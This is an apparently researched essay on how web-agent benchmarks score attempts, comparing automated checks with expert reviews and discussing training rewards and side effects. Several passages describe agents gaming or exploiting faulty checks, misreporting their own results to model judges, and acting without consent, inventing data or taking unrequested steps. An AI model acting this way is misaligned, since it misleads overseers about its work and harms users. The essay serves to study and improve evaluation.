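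The model's general accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often a correct shirt would pass. HyperAI's leaderboard *Visual Question Answering On Vqa V2 Val 1* lists a version of BLIP-2 with the same language model at 81.55% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. If that rate applied to each wish-list question independently, a correct shirt would pass both only about 67% of the time (0.8155²). The real figure is probably higher, because VQAv2 also contains harder questions, such as how many objects a picture shows. But the leaderboard's version had extra training on questions like those in VQAv2, and a version without it would do worse.

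A tester could measure BLIP-2's error rate directly by running it on product photographs that people have labelled, as Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-4's error rate on dates. The photographs should include near misses, such as teal shirts and T-shirts with collars, because an agent that makes a mistake is more likely to choose one of those than an unrelated product such as a lamp.

BLIP-2's errors could also favour some agents over others. Koh and colleagues used the same model to caption images for agents, which received the captions in place of missing `alt` texts or alongside a screenshot. If BLIP-2 misidentifies a teal shirt as green, the agent may receive a caption calling it green, and the later check may accept that choice as correct. An agent that identifies colours more accurately from the screenshot might reject the shirt and get no benefit from the error.

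One of the original experiments gives some evidence on whether an agent benefits from sharing a vision model with the evaluator, though it wasn't designed to test this. GPT-3.5 completed 2.97% of the tasks (27) with captions from BLIP-2, the evaluator's model, and 2.75% (25) with captions from LLaVA. Sharing a model gave no clear advantage, but with so few successes, a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

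BLIP-2 has the practical advantage, as a checker, that it can run on a single graphics card. It needs about 12 GB of graphics memory, according to VisualWebArena's listing on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Testers can therefore run it without paying a commercial service for each question, and they can keep the same version for years so that new scores remain comparable with old ones.

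No later benchmark appears to have kept these questions and only replaced the vision model with a newer one. *Let's Think in Two Steps* added conditions around the BLIP-2 check, and Dong and colleagues describe a move towards detailed scoring guides and models that judge the whole attempt. A current model would very likely make fewer mistakes about the colour of a shirt, but finer distinctions remain difficult. In *VisionQ* (2026), vision models had to choose which of several computer-generated images best met a stated visual criterion. The strongest model answered 68.6% of 309 questions correctly, compared with 32.2% expected from guessing.

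## How often do the checks reach the wrong verdict?

A broken locator or a teal shirt that counts as green can cause a wrong verdict on one task. Finding out how often this happens requires people to review finished attempts and compare their judgement with the evaluator's. The broadest such comparison is *AgentRewardBench*, whose reviewers looked at attempts the checks had passed and attempts they had failed.

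The language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL acted as the agents and made 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of these were WebArena and VisualWebArena. The others were AssistantBench, which sends agents to live websites, and WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++, which use business software from ServiceNow. Llama 3.3 wasn't tested on VisualWebArena because it can't take images.

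Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and agent's written reasoning from each attempt and decided whether it had achieved its goal. A second expert also labelled GPT-4o's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them, so the labels are a good but imperfect standard.

### Missed successes and false passes

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of passes that are real successes, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of real successes that pass, so false negatives lower it.

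Across the five benchmarks, the checks passed 197 of 1,106 attempts, but experts judged that 32 of those 197 had failed, which gives a precision of 83.8%. The experts judged 295 attempts successful, and the checks gave 130 of those a 0, which gives a recall of 55.9%. These figures exclude another 196 attempts that the researchers kept for development.

One of the missed successes was an answer to the WebArena question "What's the closest national park to the largest city in Maine?" The agent replied with a sentence saying that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The check required exactly "Acadia National Park", so the agent got a 0.

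On WebArena alone, precision was 79.0% and recall 53.8%, which corresponds to these counts:

| | Check returns 1 | Check returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Success according to the experts | 64 | 55 |
| Failure according to the experts | 17 | 174 |

The checks disagreed with the experts on 72 of 310 attempts, or 23%. This rate is about twice that at which two experts disagreed with each other, so differences of opinion can explain only part of the disagreement. The rates may not hold for all 812 WebArena tasks. The researchers sampled at most eight tasks from each combination of website and type of check, which gives rare combinations more weight than they have in the full benchmark.

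### Which agents lose most

The errors didn't affect all agents equally. This table compares the success rates according to the experts, the benchmark's own checks and a model judge based on GPT-4o:

| Agent | WebArena: experts | Checks | Judge | VisualWebArena: experts | Checks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | 28.3% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 35.9% | 17.4% | 47.8% |
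| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% | – | – | – |

On WebArena, the experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but the checks ranked it lower. On VisualWebArena, the experts ranked GPT-4o first, but the checks ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first.

Each of these agents attempted 78 of the WebArena tasks. The experts counted 33 successes for GPT-4o and 26 for Qwen2.5-VL, while the checks passed 20 and 23. With numbers this small, another set of tasks could easily change either ranking. The uneven treatment of the agents is harder to attribute to chance. The checks passed 88% as many of Qwen2.5-VL's attempts as the experts did, but only 61% as many of GPT-4o's and 56% as many of Claude's. One possible cause is that GPT-4o and Claude wrote full sentences more often, which would have led `exact_match` to reject more of their correct answers.

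The model judge made the opposite kind of error. It received the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the accessibility tree of the last page. Its recall was 83.1%, so it recognised many more of the real successes than the checks did, but its precision was 69.8%, meaning that roughly three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. None of the 12 judges in the study had a precision above 70%. The GPT-4o judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, which matched the checks' ranking but not the experts'.

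The judges often took the agent's account of its own work as true. In one attempt, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, but opened the second product in the first row. It wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted that. In another, the task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, and the judge counted that as a purchase. A check of the newest order would have caught that mistake. All these judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so a current model might do better.

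### From true success to measured success

Precision and recall determine how far the measured success rate is from the true one. Let T be the true rate, M the measured rate, P the precision and R the recall. The share of attempts that succeed and also pass is R × T, because a fraction R of the real successes pass. It is also P × M, because a fraction P of the passes are real successes. Setting the two equal gives

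M = T × R / P

With the pooled figures, R / P is 0.559 / 0.838, or 0.667, so the checks report about two thirds of the true success rate. For GPT-4o on WebArena, which had a true rate of 42.3%, this ratio gives a predicted rate of 28.2%, compared with the 25.6% that the checks actually reported.

The formula is exact only when P and R come from the same attempts as T, but the pooled figures are averages over four agents and five benchmarks. Using WebArena's own precision and recall gives 28.8%, which is no closer. The difference comes from GPT-4o's results, where the checks passed 20 attempts although 33 actually succeeded, a ratio of 0.61. The formula predicts 22 passes out of 78, and a difference of two is small enough to be chance.

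Precision also changes with the agent's ability, which limits how far the formula can go. An agent that never succeeds has a precision of 0 even if the checks almost never pass a bad attempt. For comparing agents of different strength, it is better to use the false positive rate F, the share of failed attempts that pass:

M = R × T + F × (1 − T)

On WebArena, the checks passed 17 of 191 failed runs, so F was 8.9%. If R, the share of successful runs that the checks pass, is 53.8%, an agent that completes 42.3% of tasks would have a measured success rate of 27.9%. An agent that completes every task would score only 53.8%, because the checks would reject the rest of its successful runs.

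### Two audits of failed attempts

Two groups of researchers have since looked for successes among attempts that the checks had marked as failures. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues published a review of 150 such attempts, 93 from the *AgentRewardBench* collection and 57 from OSWorld, a benchmark for desktop software. Two vision models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed all 150. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them without seeing the models' verdicts. These included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure.

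Among the runs marked as failures, 5 of 23 on WebArena, 3 of 23 on VisualWebArena and none of 24 on WorkArena had actually succeeded. In one of the WebArena cases, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in a forum section, that recommended a single book. Over all five benchmarks, 16 of the 150 verdicts (10.7%) were false negatives.

Another seven attempts (4.7%) had failed because the task was broken. Five were on AssistantBench tasks that use the live web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs or search engines that didn't work. The other two were on OSWorld, where one task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. The reviewers found no broken tasks in the WebArena and VisualWebArena samples.

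The samples are small, so the confidence intervals are wide. For 5 out of 23, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 42%, and 0 out of 24 is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 attempts that all four reviewed, the share of verdicts each considered wrong, broken tasks included, ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. When Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away from the two models, one found 8 false negatives instead of 14 and the other found 6 instead of 10. A review of text logs alone can therefore miss many of the evaluator's mistakes.

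*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) covers all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena, rather than a sample of them. GPT-5.5 attempted each task in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to each site's procedures. In every setting, a separate module kept notes on the agent's progress.

People then reviewed every failure. They changed a verdict to success only if the site's state, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had met the requirements. The agent's own notes didn't count as proof. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report. The reviewers kept the verdict of failure, even though GPT-5.5 had described substantial progress in its notes.

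| Setting | Passed the checks | Successes after review | Added by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 steps, guide | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 steps, guide | 51 | 63 | 12 |

The review raised the success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 without a guide seemed to complete six fewer tasks when it was allowed ten more steps, but after the review the difference was one task. A developer who relied on the raw scores might have concluded that allowing more steps made the agent less successful.

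The corrected scores are still low for a 2026 model, with a best result of 38.2%, and wrong verdicts are not the main reason. In the best setting, 32 of the 102 real failures happened because the agent scrolled up and down without finding new information, and the step limit left few steps to recover.

### Why 22% and 46% can both be right

Dong and colleagues found that 22% of WebArena failures were wrong, while the recall in *AgentRewardBench* implies that the checks missed 46% of the real successes. These figures seem to conflict but have different denominators:

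share of failures that are wrong = missed successes / all attempts that fail the check

share of successes that the checks miss = missed successes / all real successes

In the *AgentRewardBench* counts for WebArena, the checks missed 55 successes, which is 24% of the 229 attempts they marked as failures and 46% of the 119 real successes. Dong and colleagues found a similar 22%, as expected, because they sampled from the same collection of attempts. Their review is therefore a useful test of the original expert labels, but it isn't evidence about new agents.

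The table puts the studies side by side:

| Source | Benchmark | Attempts that failed the check | Share of these that were successes | Share of real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | WebArena | 229 | 24% | 46% |
| *AgentRewardBench* | VisualWebArena | 222 | 15% | 42% |
| *AgentRewardBench* | WorkArena | 30 | 10% | 8% |
| Dong and colleagues | WebArena | 23 | 22% | unknown |
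| Dong and colleagues | VisualWebArena | 23 | 13% | unknown |
| Dong and colleagues | WorkArena | 24 | 0% | unknown |
| Gan and colleagues | WebArena-Lite | 114 to 122 | 8% to 12% | at least 16% to 25% |

Dong and colleagues reviewed only a sample of failures, so nobody can calculate recall from their figures. The last entry is a minimum because Gan and colleagues reviewed all the failures but none of the passes. If some of those passes were false, there were fewer real successes than the corrected scores show, and the checks missed a larger share of them.

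The checks still seem to have missed a smaller share of successes in Gan and colleagues' study than in *AgentRewardBench*. The two studies used different tasks and agents, and Gan and colleagues' reviewers could overturn a verdict only if there was a documented fault in the evaluator. The data don't show which difference matters most.

### Wrong answers that pass

Audits of attempts marked as failures can't show how many bad attempts were marked as successes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for these in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They wrote a checklist of common benchmark faults, applied it to ten benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. They estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the same research, ddkang gives the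 range as 1.6 to 5.2 points and calls it a "misestimation", which doesn't specify whether the scores are too high or too low.

Zhu and colleagues trace the overestimate to the comparison of answers. They found that padded answers pass the substring search and that the language model marks an empty reply to an impossible task as correct, so an agent can pass such a task without writing "N/A".

They also give an example of a plain misjudgement. The task was to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard University and then drive to Logan Airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model judged this correct. Zhou and colleagues had found no errors when they tested GPT-4 on durations, but the wrong answers in that test were random. Here the wrong answer was only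 ten minutes off, and the model had to add two numbers before comparing the total with the reference.

An overestimate of up to 5.2 points is compatible with the underestimates in the other studies. In the *AgentRewardBench* sample for WebArena, the 17 false passes raised the average score by 5.5 points and the 55 missed successes lowered it by 17.7, so the measured average was 26.1% instead of 38.4%. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the average, but they occur on different attempts, so an agent can gain more from false passes than it loses from missed successes.

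### Answer matching and page checks

Most of the errors researchers traced on WebArena come from comparing the agent's written answer with a reference answer. All five false negatives Dong and colleagues found there were answers that string matching rejected, and both faults Zhu and colleagues describe also involve written answers. A task with a written answer doesn't need a locator, so these errors aren't evidence against checking the final state of a page.

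Page checks sometimes fail, but nobody seems to have published an error rate for WebArena's locators alone. Gan and colleagues name three common causes of the verdicts they overturned: strict formatting, changes to the site that the final rule missed, and a correct result followed by an invalid final action. Only the second concerns page checks, and they don't report how many of the 47 cases each one caused. The recall figures in *AgentRewardBench* combine all types of check.

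WorkArena offers some indirect evidence, because its checks read records and fields in ServiceNow's software, much as a database query would. In *AgentRewardBench*, these checks passed 34 of the 37 real successes and none of the failed attempts, so looking up a stored record seems quite reliable when the task is simple. On WorkArena++, where each task combines several smaller ones, the checks passed only 38.5% of the real successes, probably because each task has more conditions that can wrongly fail.

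Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and the evaluator's locators, which find elements by their class or position in the page, can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. In ddkang's example, a site had removed the class `search-date`, so the evaluator failed an agent that had completed the task correctly. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the broken tasks lowered one leading agent's score in this group by 28 percentage points, the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could lower it. WebArena avoids this kind of failure because it uses saved copies of websites.

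The eight false negatives that Dong and colleagues found on OSWorld had a different cause. The evaluator checked the right data, but the annotator had written a condition that didn't allow for another valid solution, so a better locator wouldn't have helped.

### Agents that score above 70%

Scoring errors of a few percentage points mattered little when the best agent completed 14% of the WebArena tasks, but several systems now report more than 70%. *OpAgent* (2026) reports 71.6% for its own system and lists ColorBrowserAgent at 71.2%. The difference is about three of the 812 tasks, so a few wrong verdicts could reverse the order.

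The choice of denominator can also shift a score by about a percentage point. Steel.dev, which keeps a public list of results, ranks a system called WebTactix first with 74.3%. That figure leaves out 13 tasks for which the project reported "N/A". WebTactix completed 594 tasks, which is 74.3% of the remaining 799 but 73.2% of all 812.

A better agent also changes which verdicts are likely to be wrong. Suppose that the checks pass 95% of real successes and 5% of failed attempts, whichever agent they score. The second formula for M then gives:

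| True success rate | Measured rate | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18.5% | 23% | 1% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 2% | 14% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 1% | 32% |

Nearly a quarter of the weak agent's passes are false, but almost all of its failures are real. The checks make the opposite error with the strongest agent, whose passes are nearly all real but a third of whose failures are actually successes. A developer who reads the strongest agent's failed attempts to find out what to improve will therefore spend much of the time on attempts that succeeded. The checks overstate the weak agent's success rate by 3.5 percentage points and understate the strongest agent's by 4, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

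The error rates from *AgentRewardBench* can't apply unchanged to these newer systems. Solving M = T × R / P for T, with WebArena's precision and recall and OpAgent's score of 71.6%, gives an impossible true success rate of 105%. So recall must be higher for OpAgent than it was for the agents of early 2025. One explanation is that developers have learned what the checks accept. The OpAgent team gave its agent tips for each website, written with human help. Tips about a site's menus help the agent do its tasks, but any tips about how to word answers would mainly raise its score.

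An agent can still score high after the faulty checks are repaired, however. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 73.9% for its largest model on all 812 tasks of WebArena Verified, the revision with repaired tasks and checks. The model completed 75.4% of the tasks that ask for information, 73.3% of those that change something on a site and 71.7% of the navigation tasks. It completed only 12 of the 48 tasks that involve more than one site, which suggests that some of the remaining failures come from the agent's own limits.

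### What each error costs in training

When verdicts are used as a training reward, a wrong one affects how the agent later behaves. In rejection fine-tuning, the simplest method, the agent makes many attempts, a program keeps those that pass, and the agent learns to imitate them. A false positive trains the agent to imitate a failed attempt, while a false negative only discards a good example. *AgentRewardBench* treats precision as the main measure for this reason.

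Based on the study's WebArena figures, the checks would keep 64 successful attempts and 17 failed ones, so 21% of the attempts they kept would be failures. The GPT-4o judge would keep more successful attempts, 106, but also about 45 failed ones, or 30% of its total.

In reinforcement learning, the agent also learns from attempts that get a 0. WebAgent-R1, a 2025 system that Gan and colleagues cite, applies reinforcement learning to long browser tasks. A false negative can do more harm in this kind of training than in rejection fine-tuning, as a common form of the method shows. The agent attempts one task several times, and the program compares each reward with the average for the group:

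advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that four of eight attempts succeed. With correct verdicts, the average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the check misses two of the successes, the average falls to 0.25. The two recognised successes now have an advantage of +0.75, but the two missed ones have −0.25, the same as the real failures, so the agent learns to avoid actions that were correct.

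If the check instead passes one of the four failures, the average is 0.625. That failure then has the same advantage as a real success, +0.375, and the agent learns to repeat it.

If such errors are random, they slow training, but the agent can still learn from the correct verdicts. If they are consistent, the agent adapts to them. When a check always rejects full sentences, the agent will learn to answer with just "Acadia National Park". This is harmless, but it raises the score without making the agent any better at finding national parks. A check that accepts any answer containing the right name rewards an agent for copying out the whole customer list, and each reward makes it more likely to do so again. The precision of a check can therefore fall during training, so a figure measured on agents that never trained on it, like those in *AgentRewardBench*, may be too optimistic. If a broken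 check fails every attempt, the agent learns nothing from it, because every advantage is 0.

Developers have started to use different evaluators for imitation learning and reinforcement learning. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent for phones, computers and the web. Its developers use a model judge to select good steps from recorded attempts, including failed ones. They found that imitating these steps worked at least as well as imitating complete attempts that had passed a program's checks. For reinforcement learning, they still write programs that inspect the resulting state, because it needs high-precision rewards. Even with strong models to help, writing and testing these programs takes a long time.

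Gan and colleagues note that researchers commonly measure the gains from training with the same automatic signals they used during development. If an agent has learned to exploit a faulty check, testing it with that check counts the exploit as progress. *OpAgent* avoids this problem in one experiment, which trained a single model on WebArena's tasks with a reward that used none of the reference answers, then scored it with the benchmark's own checks. The share of tasks that the model completed at least once in five tries rose from 27.4% to 38.1%. The model was trained on the same tasks it was tested on, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks, but it couldn't have come from learning to exploit faults in WebArena's checks during training.

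## What does a check of the final state miss?

Suppose a VisualWebArena task asks for the cheapest red blanket, and the agent buys it along with two other blankets, so the customer pays for three. The check searches only the newest order for the right product code and the word "Red". If all three blankets are in one order, the attempt scores 1 because the page contains both. If the agent placed three separate orders, the attempt scores 1 only when the right one came last, because the evaluator never opens the other two.

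The check catches mistakes its author anticipated, such as buying the wrong blanket or none, because a locator covers only what its author thought to select. An agent that buys the right blanket could also empty the customer's wish list or delete one of their reviews and still score 1. Changes like these, which the task didn't call for, are side effects, and the experts in *AgentRewardBench* labeled them separately from success.

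### Broken rules

Some misbehaviour leaves no trace in the final state, so checking more pages won't reveal it. If an agent deletes a customer's record without asking, the database ends up the same as if the agent had asked and received permission. If a sales assistant's agent opens financial reports that it isn't allowed to read, no data changes.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) added checks for rules like these to ordinary web tasks. The current version has 375 tasks, with 205 on WebArena's GitLab and shop administration sites and 170 on SuiteCRM, a customer-management program. The tasks have 3,057 rules in total, about eight each, and the agent receives the applicable rules with every observation.

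The rules fall into six groups. The agent must ask before doing anything irreversible, stay within the areas it is authorised to use, and avoid inventing data or taking steps that nobody requested. It must put the company's rules above the user's wishes, and both above the task. For example, it should keep a new GitLab repository private even if the user asks for a public one. It must also ignore hostile instructions hidden in a page and protect sensitive data. Finally, it must report problems, such as a maintenance message that blocks the task.

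To test these rules, the evaluator checks the record of the agent's actions as well as the site's pages. One function looks for a message to the user and compares it with the wording the rule requires. Another counts how often the agent took a certain action, and a third compares what the agent typed with the correct values to find invented data.

Levy and colleagues combine the results in a measure called completion under policy, or CuP. For each task, C is 1 if the agent completed it and 0 otherwise, and V is the number of rule violations across all six groups:

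CuP = C if V = 0, and 0 if V > 0

An agent that deletes the right record without asking has C = 1 and V = 1, so its CuP is 0. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. These are the results for three publicly available agents, all of which used GPT-4o:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | about 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
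| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of the completed tasks included at least one violation. About 70% of the violations involved missing consent, invented data or unrequested steps. WebVoyager broke no rule in four fifths of its completed tasks, compared with about three fifths for the other two agents. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference to WebVoyager rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply.

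CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the plain completion rate hardly changed. Much of this drop is to be expected, because an agent that follows any single rule 80% of the time will follow five independent rules only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Still, a company's procedures could easily contain more than five rules.

The size of the gap may not carry over to current agents, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. The percentages count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, so they are higher than they would be for a single attempt. The consent check measures how similar the agent's message is to a template, so an agent that asks for permission in very different words could be counted as not having asked.

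CuP covers only written rules, so an agent's buying two extra blankets counts as a violation only if one of those rules forbids unrequested purchases.

### Success that the agent did not earn

A condition can also hold before the agent does anything. The clearest example comes from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a customer and uses software tools to change bookings or orders. The evaluator then compares the database with the expected state and searches the agent's replies for required text.

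Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks are deliberately impossible. For instance, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes. It passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

An agent that refuses a task and one that does nothing leave the database in the same state, so the evaluator also has to check the reply. This works only if that check rejects an empty reply, which WebArena's model-based comparison did not do.

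Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, found a similar fault in a task on VisualWebArena's forum. The agent has to subscribe to a section, but the check only tests that three other sections are missing from the sidebar. They are missing from the start, so an agent that does nothing gets a score of 1.

Wei and colleagues also found a question that was meant to send the agent to both the forum and the offline copy of Wikipedia, but that the models could answer from memory. This question accounted for nine of the 11 successes on tasks that involved more than one site, and the agent didn't open Wikipedia in any of the nine. The answers were right, but they don't show how well the agents use websites. The researchers left both tasks out of their results.

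An agent may also deliberately exploit a weakness in the evaluator, which is one reason to keep reference answers and checking code where the agent can't access them.

### Changes left over from earlier attempts

An attempt can succeed because an earlier one created the condition it needed. Wei and colleagues ran three models on WebArena and VisualWebArena to compare six ways of presenting a page to an agent. In August 2026 they audited their results for such successes.

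Nine of VisualWebArena's forum tasks check the list of subscriptions in the sidebar. The task files include a reset setting, but it does nothing on the forum, so subscriptions accumulate across attempts. Of the 37 successes on these tasks, the audit counted six as unearned because the agent had never visited the forum section that the task required.

The six unearned successes are less than 1% of the study's 645, though the audit covered only tasks that check the sidebar. Correcting them still changed one of the study's comparisons. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, had three successes on these tasks when it received pages as text, and all three were unearned. Before the correction, it scored 2.96 percentage points higher on the forum with text than with annotated screenshots, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Afterwards the difference was 1.48 points and the interval included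 zero.

On WebArena, the audit covered 50 attempts at five tasks and found no unearned successes among the 37 that passed. Wei and colleagues call this count a lower bound because their test only checks whether the agent reached the right section. If an earlier attempt has already subscribed to that section, an agent can open it, see a button marked "Unsubscribe", and stop. They confirmed one such case by hand, and the audit still counts it as earned.

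Leftover changes also make task order matter. Two agents don't face the same test if they attempt the same tasks in different orders, or if one runs after the other on the same copy of the site.

### The same zero for every failure

Wei and colleagues scored 7,686 attempts, giving 645 a 1 and the other 7,041 a 0. Koh and colleagues left finer-grained scores for later work. Such scores would separate the failed attempts that came close from those that never got started.

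*Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports two such failures on a task that asked agents to find a message from a colleague and react to it with a fire emoji. The agent GUI-Owl reached the right conversation but chose the wrong emoji, while another agent, Fara, never found the message. A check for the fire emoji gives both agents the same failing score.

The same study measured how much information a single success rate leaves out. It used ten specially built websites that record each meaningful step, such as a search or the opening of a product's page. The researchers split each attempt into exploration and execution. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its final action was the right one. The execution success rate is the share of those successful explorations in which the agent then completed the task.

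| Agent | Overall success | Exploration | Execution after successful exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| UI-TARS | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |

UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl but is worse at finishing the task. The differences are only about five or six percentage points, but they mean the two developers should work on different problems. Fara and UI-TARS also reach similar results, but Fara takes 19 browser steps on average, compared with 35 for UI-TARS.

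Measuring this requires websites whose software keeps such a record. On an existing site, it is simpler to grade attempts by giving credit for each check that passes. An agent that changes the price of the white car but not the description would then get 1/2 instead of 0.

Partial credit can change which agent looks better. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested language models on 224 tasks in copies of office programs such as Slack and Google Calendar, which the models operate by writing code instead of using web pages. It reported the percentage of tasks completed and a partial-credit score based on the share of conditions met. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 out of 100 on partial credit and Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.8, but Gemini completed 67% of the tasks and Grok only 52%. The partial-credit scores alone would not show that Gemini is the better choice for a user who needs finished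 work.

A half-finished task can also be worse than one the agent never began. If a customer wants to exchange a blue blanket for a red one, an agent that cancels the old order but fails to place the new one meets one of two conditions. It would get half the credit even though the customer is left with no blanket. It therefore seems best to report partial credit alongside the success rate, not in place of it.

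### Forbidding, testing and resetting

An annotator can guard against a particular side effect by adding a check that forbids it, such as `must_exclude`. To catch the extra blankets this way, the annotator would have to forbid the code of every other product in the shop. It would be easier for the evaluator to require exactly one new order with exactly one item in it, but that still wouldn't catch a deleted review.

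A benchmark's developers can run every check on a freshly reset site without using an agent. This exposes conditions that hold from the start, as well as a mistyped `must_exclude` check. Any task that passes is either faulty or has "no change" as its correct result. The developers can also publish the total score of an agent that does nothing. If readers of the τ-bench results had known that this score was 38% on the airline tasks, they would have seen that a score of 35% was no evidence of skill.

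A test on a fresh site can't reveal changes left over from earlier attempts. The evaluator can find those by running the check again just before each attempt and flagging the task if it already passes. This would have caught the subscriptions in the August audit. It adds at most a few page loads per attempt. However, some checks can't run in advance, such as one that needs the address of a post that doesn't exist yet.

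Resetting the site before every attempt prevents the problem but takes time. If each reset takes a minute, resetting before each of the 812 WebArena tasks would add about 13.5 hours to a test that runs one task at a time. Testers can reduce this delay by running several copies of the site in parallel, which requires more computers. They also have to confirm that the reset works, because the VisualWebArena reset setting that Wei and colleagues examined did nothing on the forum.

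### Comparing the whole site before and after

All these checks still depend on someone predicting what might go wrong. An evaluator can avoid much of that by saving all the site's data before the attempt and comparing it with the data afterwards.

For *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) built 11 imitations of well-known websites, including Amazon, Gmail and Uber, that make this comparison easy. Each site keeps its changing data in the browser's local storage, a small store that a page can read and write. Opening the address `/clear` restores the original data, and opening `/finish` displays everything that has changed since the start. For a task that changes something, the evaluator tests these changes against conditions that the annotator wrote in advance. The attempt gets a 1 only if all the conditions hold exactly. Of the 112 tasks, 63 also have intermediate goals that can earn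 partial credit.

REAL's list of differences would include the two extra blankets, which makes such side effects easy to find. But as Garg and colleagues describe the rule, an attempt passes when all the conditions hold, whatever else has changed. The extra blankets would count against the agent only if one of the conditions covered them, for instance by specifying the number of orders.

Pysklo and colleagues do penalise them. Their evaluator copies all the tables of a program's database before and after the attempt and lists every row that the agent added, deleted or changed. In their format, the main condition for the blanket task might look like this:

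```json
{
  "diff_type": "added",
  "entity": "order_items",
  "where": {"product_code": "B0983XCYK6", "colour": "Red"},
  "expected_count": 1
}
```

An attempt passes if it meets two requirements:

- Every condition holds for the list of changes.
- Every change on the list either falls under one of the conditions or affects only fields that the annotator has marked as ignored.

If the agent buys three different blankets, the list has three new rows in `order_items`. The condition accounts for only one of them, so the attempt fails, whether the agent placed one order or three and whichever blanket it ordered last. Deleting a review would also fail the attempt, although nobody wrote a condition about reviews. The rule applies to partial credit too, so an agent that meets eight of ten conditions but deletes something unrelated gets 0 instead of 8.

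This strictness makes more work for the annotator, because a website changes much more than the one record that matters. When a customer buys a blanket, the shop may also create an invoice, reduce its stock by one and update the time of the customer's last visit. The annotator has to write conditions for these changes or mark them as ignored. Pysklo and colleagues reviewed the conditions and the ignored fields by hand for every task, to exclude harmless differences such as the time of a record's last update.

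If the annotator forgets to exclude data that can differ between correct attempts, the evaluator can fail a correct attempt. For example, if the shop stores a list of recently viewed products, an agent that looks at five blankets before choosing will leave a longer list than an agent that goes straight to the right blanket. An evaluator that doesn't ignore this list will fail at least one of these agents because of the route it took, which checking the final state was meant to avoid. Ignoring too much lets incorrect attempts pass. If the annotator excludes the whole address table because the shop updates it at checkout, the evaluator will miss an agent that overwrites the customer's home address.

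A little evidence suggests that comparing stored data is less accurate in practice than it sounds. *WAREX* (2025), which tested how agents cope with unreliable websites, used REAL's model judge for all 112 tasks on the grounds that it was more accurate than the check of local storage. The paper gives no error rates for either method. The local storage check tests fixed conditions, so the problem may be how the annotators wrote them.

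The method also needs full access to the stored data, which rules out live shops.

Even a complete comparison of the data before and after a run can miss changes that the agent made and then undid. If an agent makes a private repository public and changes it back a minute later, the two copies of the data may be identical, although somebody could have downloaded the code in between.

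## What else can the outcome be read from?

An evaluator can check a network trace, which is a log of the browser's requests to the site, instead of opening a page and running a locator. If an agent makes a private GitLab repository public and then undoes the change, the trace shows both changes because the browser has to send a request for each. The evaluator can also query the site's records directly. On live websites, where testers have no access to those records, a model judge can look at screenshots of the attempt and decide whether it succeeded.

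### Checking the browser's requests

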